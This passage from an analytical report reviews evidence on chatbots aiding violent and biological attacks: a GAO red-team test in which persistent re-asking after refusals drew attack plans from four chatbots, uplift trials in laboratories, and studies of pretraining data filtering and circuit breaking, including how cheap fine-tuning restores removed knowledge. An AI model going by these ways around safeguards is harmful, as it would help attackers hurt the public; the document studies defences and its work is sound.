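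Anthropic also objected, with good reason, to comparing the models with one another. GAO tested each chatbot once, on a single scenario. A chatbot that gave a bomb plan might have withheld a grid plan, or might have withheld the bomb plan in another run. Random assignment kept the investigators from matching each chatbot to the scenario it would handle worst, but a single run can't show whether a chatbot did badly because it was weak or because its scenario was hard. GAO also hid the chatbots' names, so customers and regulators can't use the results to choose between products anyway.

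Four successes out of four make it unlikely that such plans are very hard to get, but they don't show that anyone can get one every time. If each attempt had only a 50% chance of success, all four would still succeed one time in sixteen.

Hassan has drawn stronger conclusions, saying that a terrorist can now log on and leave with a "concrete playbook" in under 12 hours, and that without action by Congress a major attack planned with AI is a matter of time. Investigators did roughly what she describes, but the test did not measure how many terrorists would try, or how many of those would get as far as an attack. She is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027 and has promised that one of its first hearings will be on the risks of AI. The committee could usefully ask for a second round of tests on current models, with several runs for each.

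### Two tests that report rates

Other organisations have tried to measure how often chatbots help, using many more conversations but much less checking. For *Killer Apps*, published in March 2026, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate and the broadcaster CNN tested ten popular chatbots. The testers posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence. On average, the chatbots helped them about three quarters of the time and discouraged them in about 12% of cases, but Claude and Snapchat's My AI usually refused.

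The group counted an answer as help if it gave the boy something he could act on, such as a place or a weapon. Much of this was ordinary information. A map of a school campus, for example, counted if he had already shown an interest in school violence. The rule is defensible, since a person who had heard the whole conversation wouldn't give him the map. But it means the high rate mainly measures how often the chatbots failed to take account of what he had said earlier. It doesn't show that three quarters of the answers taught him anything he couldn't have quickly found elsewhere.

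Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps online platforms deal with terrorist content, scored the 27 models it tested by whether they fully refused, which they did 57% of the time. The other 43% covers any reply short of a full refusal, from one that declines the main request but adds a little background to one that gives complete instructions, so it is an upper limit on the share of dangerous answers.

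The models Tech Against Terrorism tested did better than those in *Killer Apps*, even though it used a stricter standard that counted anything short of full refusal against the model. The difference must therefore come from the prompts and the choice of models. Developers train models hardest to refuse requests that sound like terrorism, and prompts from terrorism cases are more likely to sound like it than a boy's question about a school. The ten chatbots in *Killer Apps* also included companion apps, which their makers design for friendly conversation.

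Neither rate predicts whether a persistent attacker would succeed. The prewritten prompts that GAO's investigators tried first failed on every platform, so all four chatbots would have scored perfectly on a benchmark made up of only those prompts. When the investigators kept asking after being refused, the same chatbots produced attack plans within hours.

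## Trials of whether a chatbot makes a beginner more capable

GAO's investigators planned their attacks only with chatbots, so their test couldn't show how far they would have got with a search engine. An uplift trial makes this comparison by randomly assigning untrained people to attempt the same task with either a model and the internet or the internet alone. Anthropic considers the internet alone the right baseline because it is the most easily accessible alternative. If participants chose their own group, those who picked the chatbot might also be more patient or better with computers, and researchers couldn't tell what had helped them. Random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly if the groups are large enough.

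RAND, a US research institute, and OpenAI ran early trials of this kind in 2024, but their participants worked only on paper. Laboratory trials are rarer, and the first ones had very few participants. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to make a small protein.

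### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The non-profit Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial so far, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results ("LLM" means large language model). The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. The researchers gave 77 of them chatbots and internet access. The other 76 had only the internet, without the AI summaries that search engines now show.

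The chatbot group could use the best models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered at the time, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5. The safety classifiers were off, so the trial measured how much the models could help without them. All participants had four hours of training in using chatbots before they were randomly assigned to groups.

The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks, which together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure tiny volumes with a pipette, keep human cells growing, assemble rings of DNA, use cells to produce a harmless virus, and measure an amount of RNA. Staff told them what to achieve, but they had to find a procedure themselves and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The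 staff who judged their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: cells, DNA and virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so, and five of the 76 without. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet alone | Internet and chatbots |
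|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% |

The clearest difference was in growing cells, where the chatbot group also succeeded about six days sooner. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. This difference narrowly missed that threshold, at 5.9%. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, where 80% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 63% of the other group. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and one may well be significant by chance.

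Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into smaller steps, and the chatbot group was ahead on 21 of 22 (Active Site counts 16 of 17 in its summary). These steps are not independent of each other. Someone who starts a task well counts towards every step they go on to reach, so a moderate early advantage can reappear in many later steps.

### What four successes against five can show

At the usual 95% level, the main result is compatible with anything from chatbots cutting the success rate to a quarter to chatbots multiplying it by 2.6. Applied to the internet group's 6.6%, that is a range from under 2% to about 17%. The trial therefore doesn't show that the chatbots made no difference, since they could have hindered beginners or more than doubled their chance of success.

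The range is so wide because only nine people succeeded. With two more successes, the chatbot group would have been ahead, six to five. If the chatbots had helped a lot and twelve of the 77 people using them had succeeded, their success rate would have been 15.6%, well over twice the internet group's. Yet on the statistical test that the researchers used, chance alone would produce such a result about 6% of the time, so they would have needed thirteen successes to report a significant difference.

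Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Based on pilot work, they had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the chatbot group to complete the core tasks, and 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, they would have needed about 350 in each.

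The trial's data make it unlikely that chatbots raised the success rate by more than about seven percentage points. Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) had on average forecast a gain of 15 points, from 12% without chatbots to 27% with them. That forecast also amounts to a 2.25-fold increase, which the data don't rule out. So the forecasters clearly overestimated how many beginners would succeed, but they may or may not have overestimated how much chatbots would help in proportion.

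The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. Its best estimate was that the chatbot multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6, and it put the probability of some benefit at about 86%. They chose this analysis after the main one proved too weak, and it lets the results of each task influence the estimates for the others, though the tasks are quite different. Still, the trial is better summarized as showing that there is probably a modest benefit than as showing no effect.

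An average can also obscure the results of the most able participants, who matter most because an attack may need only one such person. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, so anyone who passed the DNA and virus tasks had completed all three. Nine of the 153 participants did this, compared with about four expected if success at the DNA task had been unrelated to success at the virus task. Success was therefore concentrated in a few able people, and the trial included too few of them to show more than very little about how much a chatbot helps someone like that.

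### Answering questions and writing plans

The result surprised many experts because models had done so well on written tests. The best known of these is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Its questions, often accompanied by a photograph, cover laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. The model o3 outperformed 94% of experts on it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a newer model's results, notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack.

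In the hardest version of the test, a person or model must select every true statement and none of the false ones. Experts score 22.1% on average, according to Anthropic, but even someone who knows virology well can score this low. If a question has five statements and an expert judges each one correctly 74% of the time, she will get all five right only 22% of the time. A model that is somewhat more reliable on each statement can score far higher.

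Even a perfect score on the test wouldn't show that a beginner can get the same answers from the model. Experts wrote the questions, so they already include the relevant details in the right terms. A beginner whose cell culture is dying may not know which details to mention. He also can't tell a good answer from a bad one. He needs a long series of good answers, but the test marks each question separately.

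Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested beginners on biology questions. Those with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets of questions for which expert scores existed. But the models often did better alone than with a beginner using them, so beginners weren't getting the full benefit of the models. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post about the study, puts beginners' accuracy at 5% without a model and 17% with one, which is slightly less than a fourfold improvement. By those figures, beginners with a model would still have got about five answers in six wrong.

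Other trials score written plans. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had Claude without its safeguards scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. One of Anthropic's markers of significant extra risk is a fivefold ratio, which this trial could not have shown because even a perfect score would have been only four times the control group's 25%.

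Such a small trial can find a clear difference because graders give partial credit, so everyone's score carries some information. In the laboratory, nearly everyone simply counted as a failure. But partial credit also makes a plan look better than it is. Every participant in Anthropic's trial made at least one critical mistake, and a plan with a critical mistake won't work even if it is 63% right. Anthropic cautions that written trials are a weak substitute for real events, which also depend on practical skill, access to materials and persistence.

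### Tacit knowledge and bad advice

The usual explanation for the gap between written knowledge and performance in the lab is tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. A cell biologist can see at a glance that a culture is unhealthy, and she keeps it free of contamination without thinking about it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, which fits this explanation, since a video can show a movement that is hard to describe.

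Tacit knowledge covers skills of very different difficulty. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, estimate that a beginner can learn to use a pipette or work cleanly within days under supervision and within weeks alone. They expect learning to run a whole procedure and recognise common failures to take weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to different equipment or local conditions would take months to years, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures would take years. They argue that the simplest route to a dangerous outcome requires only basic skills, so it would be unwise to rely on inexperience for protection.

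The trial gives them some support. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher or a chatbot. But most people did not finish the DNA and virus tasks in eight weeks. A determined attacker could take longer, but would also have to obtain the materials and a laboratory, which the trial provided, and carry out the tasks as one continuous project. The trial's harmless virus is also generally easier to make than influenza.

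Frequent wrong advice from the chatbots, as well as a lack of skill, held the participants back. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reanalysed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Part of the DNA task needed no manual skill, as participants only had to choose the right DNA pieces from a catalogue and the right method for joining them. Of the 60 people in the chatbot group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right ones. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used wrong pieces and four more used the wrong method.

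That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them did. Of the 48 who failed, 31 had made a wrong choice that they could have got right at a desk. If a better model had led all sixty to the right choice, and the same share had then succeeded at the bench, about 25 people would have passed. That is a third of the chatbot group, compared with 18% of those who had only the internet. The true figure would probably be lower, because people who chose correctly despite poor advice may also have been better at the practical work.

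Some participants also made little use of the models. Forty per cent never uploaded an image, though a photograph is often the easiest way to show a chatbot what has gone wrong. More use wouldn't necessarily have helped, since the heaviest users did no better at growing cells than the others. Over the eight weeks, participants with chatbots lost some confidence in the tools' usefulness, while those without them increasingly believed they were missing something.

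### Newer models and other kinds of attack

These findings apply to models from mid-2025. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes seen in the trial and cope better with badly worded questions. The researchers therefore expect that a new trial could find more uplift. There appears to be no published laboratory trial of beginners with models from late 2026, and the 2025 result is a poor guide to what a beginner could do today.

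Trials take so long that newer models come out before they finish. A researcher who worked on the trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, recalls that companies launched four new leading models while it was running. The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. He suggests running such trials about twice a year to check whether people are still interpreting the results of quicker written tests correctly. Companies have reported few trials themselves. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven companies to have reported any, although OpenAI had published its study of an older model the year before.

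It is also unclear how much more dangerous a given amount of uplift would make the world. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, they would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely. Presumably they expect most people who gain the skill to lack the materials or the wish to use it. Trained biologists may be a greater worry than beginners because they have less to learn and can spot more of a model's mistakes. However, METR's author warns that trials with teams of experts will be much harder to run.

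These trials all concern biology, and there seem to be none on explosives, firearms or planning an attack. Researchers can't ask beginners to build bombs, but they could substitute a safe task, as Active Site did by using a harmless virus. For example, a trial could ask people to repair an unfamiliar engine with and without a chatbot, which would be similar to some of the help that Boko Haram's members described.

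The laboratory results are hard to apply to conventional violence, which usually takes less skill. The chatbots raised the success rate most, in percentage points, on growing cells, which about half of the beginners could do without one. If chatbots generally help most with tasks that a person can almost do alone, they may help more with a conventional attack of moderate difficulty than with a biological one. But five tasks are too few to establish this pattern, and the simplest attacks are so easy that a chatbot can add almost nothing.

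## Training a model without the dangerous documents

The models in the Cambridge laboratory trial had learned their biology in pretraining, and normally only refusals and classifiers keep users from accessing such knowledge. Neither safeguard lasts in an open-weight model. Data filtering is meant to avoid this weakness by removing dangerous documents before training, so that the model never learns what a jailbreak would try to extract.

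Testing whether this works is expensive, because researchers have to train at least two models from scratch, one with the documents and one without. *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025) is the most thorough public attempt. O'Brien and colleagues removed text on biology close to weapons research from the training data, then tried to teach the model what it had missed. The team came from the open-model non-profit EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

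### A word list and a classifier

A training collection holds hundreds of millions of documents, so having a large model read them all would cost too much. O'Brien and colleagues first narrowed the collection with a word list. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific papers that an earlier project had identified as close to biological weapons work, which gave them about 6,000 terms. A simple program running on ordinary processors then searched more than 400 million documents for these terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and stayed in the training text. The rest went on to the next stage.

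Words alone can't reliably identify dangerous documents, since "pathogen" appears in papers on modifying viruses and also in advice on washing salad. The second stage is a classifier, a small model that the researchers fine-tuned on 198,184 examples of weapons-related biology, general biology and other text. It scores each flagged document, and the program removes those that score above a set threshold. Because most documents had already passed the word-list stage, the classifier needed only 0.83% as much computation as training the language model. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 graphics processors.

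In practice, most of the filtering relied on the word list alone. Training had a main phase of 500 billion tokens and a final phase of 50 billion, which contained more scientific and instructional text. In the main phase, the researchers removed every document that the word list had flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents, or more than 30 million. They used the classifier only in the final phase of one version, called the weak filter, where it cleared nearly half of the flagged documents and so reduced the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. If the same proportion held in the main phase, even the classifier would have judged some 16 million of the documents removed there harmless. The researchers chose to remove too many documents so that they would miss few dangerous ones, so their results show the effects of broad filtering.

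They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, or learned numbers, which differed only in their training text. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, using some documents twice in the filtered models to make up for those removed. These models are small and weak by the standards of 2026, and the researchers didn't train them to hold a conversation. They stopped training once the unfiltered model scored 50% on their main test, to save money for further filtering experiments.

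### An exam that rewards the longest answer

The test was the biology part of WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. It has about 1,200 questions with four possible answers each. Specialists wrote them to cover knowledge that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself, so that researchers can publish the questions and their results. One question is which type of modified virus is best at carrying genes into cells, a topic that also matters in gene therapy.

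Random guessing gives a score of 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46%, presumably because people who write exam questions word the correct answer most carefully. The unfiltered model scored 50%, only four points higher. A model that had lost all its biology knowledge could still score 46% by choosing the longest answers, which would hide most of a filter's effect.

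The researchers therefore made two stricter versions of the test. For the first, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The second has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the options side by side. The researchers measure the probability the model gives each answer, adjust for the answer's length, and count the answer with the highest adjusted probability as the model's choice.

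When the test didn't show the answer options, the filtered models did no better than guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they did clearly worse than the unfiltered model but still better than chance, perhaps because some shortcuts remained. Their general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension hardly changed, although the strong filter, which used only the word list throughout, slightly reduced general knowledge.

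A low score on WMDP shows that a model lacks certain facts. The test doesn't measure whether the model can guide someone through a procedure or work out why the procedure failed, which was the help beginners in the laboratory needed most.

### Trying to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that developers apply to a trained model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a pattern of numbers that later layers build on. Circuit breaking trains a small set of additional weights to keep the patterns for harmless text the same and change those for dangerous text into unrelated patterns that later layers can't use. Much of the knowledge probably remains in the model, but it no longer reaches the output.

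Before the researchers fine-tuned the models, the two methods did about equally well. Circuit breaking was slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering was slightly better when the options were hidden. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model, and doing so on Wikipedia articles that weren't about weapons undid circuit breaking. The filtered models learned nothing dangerous from the same articles. A company that used circuit breaking could therefore remove the safeguard by accident while adapting a model to its own business.

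The researchers next fine-tuned the models on the 24,453 papers themselves. Two passes through the papers, about 300 million tokens in all, took about 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after processing a batch of text. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer, and circuit breaking again failed early. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models improved but were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered model at the end. Because the researchers stopped at about 10,000 steps, the test doesn't show how many it would take to break the protection.

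In one respect this attack was easier than a real one, because the researchers trained the model on the same body of papers that the exam questions came from. Creating WMDP cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues think a real attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars, and find experts, to put together good training material.

However, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing for one such run costs only about $50, and they write that less than $100 would reverse the safeguard. That overstates the result, since the filtered models hadn't fully recovered, but even a run several times as long would cost only a few hundred dollars. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands.

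Combining filtering with circuit breaking protected the models against more kinds of attack than either method did alone. Circuit breaking also helped when the dangerous text was in the prompt, where filtering is of little use. But no combination protected a model when the researchers both fine-tuned it and gave it the text.

The researchers also tried to teach the models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet insert errors into the papers and added the altered versions to the final phase of training. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the test.

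### Where Anthropic's 33% comes from

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) described a similar experiment at Anthropic in the same month. It reports that removing text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data reduced a model's performance on harmful questions by 33%.

Guessing gives 25% accuracy on WMDP questions, so only the part of a score above 25% reflects knowledge. The unfiltered model scored 33.7%, which is 8.7 percentage points above guessing, and the filtered model scored 30.8%, which is 5.8 points above. The 33% comes from dividing the drop of 2.9 points by 8.7.

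This is a reasonable way to calculate the effect, but the change is small in absolute terms. On a test of 100 questions, the filtered model would get about 31 right instead of 34. If a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest, these accuracies (30.8% and 33.7%) mean that filtering reduced the share it knows by a third, from about 12% to about 8%. Each accuracy also has a margin of 0.4 points, and if these margins are standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 44%. Chen and colleagues also compared several levels of strictness before choosing one to report, which tends to make the chosen one look better than it is.

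O'Brien and colleagues probably saw a larger effect because they removed any document with two suspicious words, whereas Anthropic tried to remove only the harmful ones. Those were difficult to identify. Chen and colleagues compared six methods of doing so but had no labelled documents to test them on, so they generated some. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to ordinary science questions as harmless examples, and had a version of the model that did not refuse answer WMDP questions for the harmful ones.

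Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written rules about what counts as harmful, was the best at telling harmful documents from harmless ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful documents a classifier catches with the share of flagged documents that are actually harmful, was 0.96 out of 1. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94. Running Sonnet on the whole training text would have cost too much, so the researchers had the small model scan everything and, in one variant, added Sonnet as a second step. The small model worked better alone. With Sonnet added, the model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered text, though the difference is small and may be chance.

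The likely reason is that the test documents didn't resemble the real ones. They were all neat answers to exam questions, written by one model. Real training text includes lecture notes, patents, forum arguments and long papers in which only one paragraph matters. A classifier that is excellent at sorting exam answers can still sort these poorly. Chen and colleagues also suspect that what makes a document harmful is hard to put into written rules, and that a fine-tuned model learns it better from examples. In a two-step filter, the second classifier usually reviews only what the first has flagged, so any document it wrongly clears goes back into the training text.

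A classifier's score is therefore a poor guide to how well a filter works. To find out, researchers have to train a model on the filtered text and test it, which is far more expensive.

### Removing words instead of documents

Removing whole documents discards a lot of harmless text, since a long article on farming may contain only two sentences about a disease. In January 2026 Rathi and Radford tried removing single tokens instead. Their models were too small to have any dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They tried to make a model bad at medicine while keeping it good at related areas of biology.

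The researchers first needed to know which words were medical. They used a tool that breaks down a larger model's internal activity into thousands of features. About 600 of these responded to medical text, and the researchers marked the words that strongly activated at least two of them. They then trained a small classifier on the marked text. It uses the words on both sides of each word, because only the context shows whether "virus" refers to an illness or a computer program. In the milder version of the method, the language model still receives the medical words as input but isn't trained to predict them. The stronger version replaces them with a blank.

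Filtering had more effect on larger models. Blanking out the medical words in the training data left the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had the same effect as cutting the computing power to about 1/30.

These multiples are so large partly because models improve slowly as computing power grows. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power reduces a model's prediction error by a tenth. A factor of 7,000 is almost four tenfold steps, so the filtered model's error would be about 50% higher than the unfiltered model's. A factor of 30 would make it about 17% higher.

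The difference is still clear in the models' output. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, and one of them generated the sentence "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". An answer like this could mislead a patient as well as a poisoner, so a developer who filters out a subject still has to train the model to decline questions about it.

### Making the knowledge harder to restore

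In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used the documents they had removed, to make the filtered knowledge harder to restore. They too used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining text, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them. They call this suppression.

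They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model of the same size did. The table shows how many tokens this took.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
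| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The ratio grows quickly with size, which is promising, but the amounts of text are small. A hundred thousand tokens is about one book, and two million is about twenty. Medical papers are easy to download in those quantities. Every model in the study caught up with its unfiltered counterpart.

The number of tokens it takes to undo a filter depends a great deal on how researchers measure recovery. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well their models predicted medical papers, which is partly a matter of vocabulary and style that a model can pick up from a few books. O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models hadn't caught up after 300 million tokens, tested specific facts, and a model has to encounter each of these or be able to infer it. When Glarou and Jaggi also tested their two largest models on medical exam questions, suppression still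 had some effect at the end of a longer attack.

Filtering matters most for specialised biological models, which learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of human language. Developers usually release the weights of these models. Wei, Siegel and Henderson note in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that developers rely on filtering to prevent the misuse of models such as Evo 2.

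Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. Larger models lost more, as in Rathi and Radford's study. On one task, predicting how mutations change a protein, the largest unfiltered model did better than the smallest for both viral and other proteins. With the same increase in size, the filtered models improved almost as much on other proteins but only 36% as much on viral ones. Much of the damage was to predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. This was the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had made the largest model worse at predicting the effects of mutations.

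Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance at every model size. For the largest model this cost between $47 and $79, and nearly all of the data is in public databases. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. The models also needed data on a virus family to perform well on it, because they didn't generalize easily from other families. Restricting access to the most dangerous sequences might therefore protect more than filtering does, provided they aren't already public.

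### What a filter costs and what it misses

Scientists need much of the knowledge that a filter removes. O'Brien and colleagues found almost no loss in general biology, but they tested this with school and college questions. They left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP, so their results don't show what a virologist would lose.

Anthropic found the trade-off unacceptable. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards there, later explained that removing only the documents directly about chemical and biological weapons had little effect. Removing enough to make a difference would probably have meant cutting a very broad range of biology and chemistry. The company decided to rely instead on classifiers that screen conversations, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do.

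More precise methods might reduce the loss of useful knowledge. In the largest models that Glarou and Jaggi tested, filtering alone raised the error on biology questions about a third as much as it raised the error on medical questions. With suppression added, the ratio was about a seventh. A company that keeps its weights private could also offer the filtered model to the public and an unfiltered one to vetted scientists. Rathi and Radford found that a developer could later teach a filtered model the missing subject without training a new model from scratch.

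The two uses are harder to separate in computer security, because whoever can find a flaw to repair it can usually also exploit it. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had removed data on cyberattacks from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping general programming. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The filtered model failed twice as often, but it still attacked software better than its predecessor. This is the clearest public figure for filtering in a leading model, and the effect is much weaker than in the small models.

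Every filter also misses some documents. To test the effect of such errors, Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabeled some words. Even a few additional errors made filtering much less effective, and their best classifier already mislabeled 11% of words. A developer can compensate by lowering the threshold for removal, but this also removes more harmless text. Rathi and Radford also warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Filtering would then stop becoming more effective as models grow and start becoming less effective.

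Some researchers worry that a model trained without harmful text will recognise harm less well. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which some attacks worked better on models trained without toxic writing than on unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering is better at keeping knowledge out of a model than attitudes. A model needs no special information to be insulting or to go along with a harmful request, and it can learn to do both from almost any text. A laboratory technique is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that has never encountered them can't describe it, however compliant it is. This explanation fits the results so far, but nobody has tested it directly.

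The refusal experiment by Rathi and Radford partly supports them. They trained several models to decline medical questions and answer all others. The model trained with words blanked out declined twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, and hardly any others. The model trained without whole medical documents declined non-medical questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think blanking makes the task easy because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. But this also makes the refusals less precise. The filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would struggle to teach them to answer questions about one and refuse the other.

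Outsiders can rarely check any of this for commercial models. O'Brien and colleagues complain that companies mention filtering without describing their methods, how much they removed or what effect it had. OpenAI, for instance, described the filter for its open-weight model gpt-oss in a single sentence. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, the senior researcher on O'Brien's study, called the companies "incredibly secretive". The companies don't want to help competitors or give copyright holders evidence for a lawsuit.

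Even when a company lists what it removed, the word "filtering" can mislead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* of November 2026 mentions filtering for harmful content, but the categories it names are mainly personal data and material "not safe for work", which usually means pornography. It leaves filtering for individual harms to future models. Companies do have one good reason to withhold details, since an attacker could use a list of the removed documents to find dangerous material. But they could do as O'Brien and colleagues did, and publish their code and models without the filtered data.

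O'Brien himself has become more doubtful about filtering. In autumn 2026 he wrote that he was somewhat worried his work had "painted a too rosy picture of data filtering". He thought the paper should have stressed that filtering is not enough for open-weight models, because an attacker can fine-tune them or put the missing text in the prompt. In 2025 he had played this down because he thought someone who already has the text gains little from a model. He changed his mind after AI agents helped him enormously in running his experiments, even though he can program. He still wants developers to filter, but he expects the protection to weaken as models improve and thinks they should look for protection that lasts.

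### Knowledge of ordinary violence

None of these studies tried to remove knowledge of ordinary violence, such as shootings, stabbings and homemade bombs, and nobody appears to have published a test of doing so. Web pages that discuss or promote hate or violence are few enough to filter out. In the FineWeb collection, they make up less than half the share that O'Brien and colleagues removed. But those pages include a good part of the world's news and history. A model trained without them would know little about wars, genocides or terrorism, and would be little use to a journalist, a criminal lawyer or someone who wants to know whether a partner's threats are serious.

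A filter would also have trouble finding the right pages. A list of 6,000 terms can find much of the writing on virology because the field has a distinctive vocabulary, but accounts of attacks mostly use common words like "car", "knife", "crowd" and "station". Mendu and colleagues' sorting program missed more than half of the pages that promoted hate or violence. At FineWeb's rate, a collection of 400 million documents would contain 14 million that discuss hate or violence, and even a classifier that missed only one in twenty would leave 700,000 of them in the training text. Filtering works best when few documents contain a fact, but the basic facts of violence are in novels, films, court reports and children's history books.

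Explosives and the modification of weapons are more promising subjects for a filter. Like virology, they have technical terms and a limited specialist literature, and most attackers can't work out the details for themselves. Violent groups also want this knowledge, as Boko Haram's bomb-makers showed. Mining engineers and bomb disposal teams would lose some help, though they could be vetted and given access to a complete model. But a group that already has the manuals could paste them into the conversation or fine-tune an open-weight model on them.

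Removing single words or sentences might work well for news reports. A report on a bombing could keep what it says about the victims, the trial and the political background, and lose only the two sentences on how the device worked. This wouldn't help with the hospital report on a poisoned patient, because the doctor and the poisoner need the same sentences. Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate the two.

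Much of the help chatbots have given people with violent plans is of this entangled kind, including the instructions for jumping a trench and the plans that GAO's investigators obtained. The investigators' plans combined public facts, and a model learns how to combine facts from all its training text. No developer could remove that ability and still have a useful product.

Extremist manifestos would be easier to remove, since they are rarer than news reports and few people would miss them. But they mostly convey attitudes, and filtering doesn't reliably change a model's attitudes. Removing them might also make a model worse at noticing when a user's writing has begun to resemble a manifesto.

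## Storing dangerous knowledge in a removable part of the model

Data filtering gives a developer one model with one fixed set of knowledge. A vaccine laboratory needs a model that knows virology in depth, but the developer may not want to offer the same knowledge to the public. To serve both by filtering, the developer would have to pay for two full training runs, and for a third if a bank wanted a model to help defend its computers.

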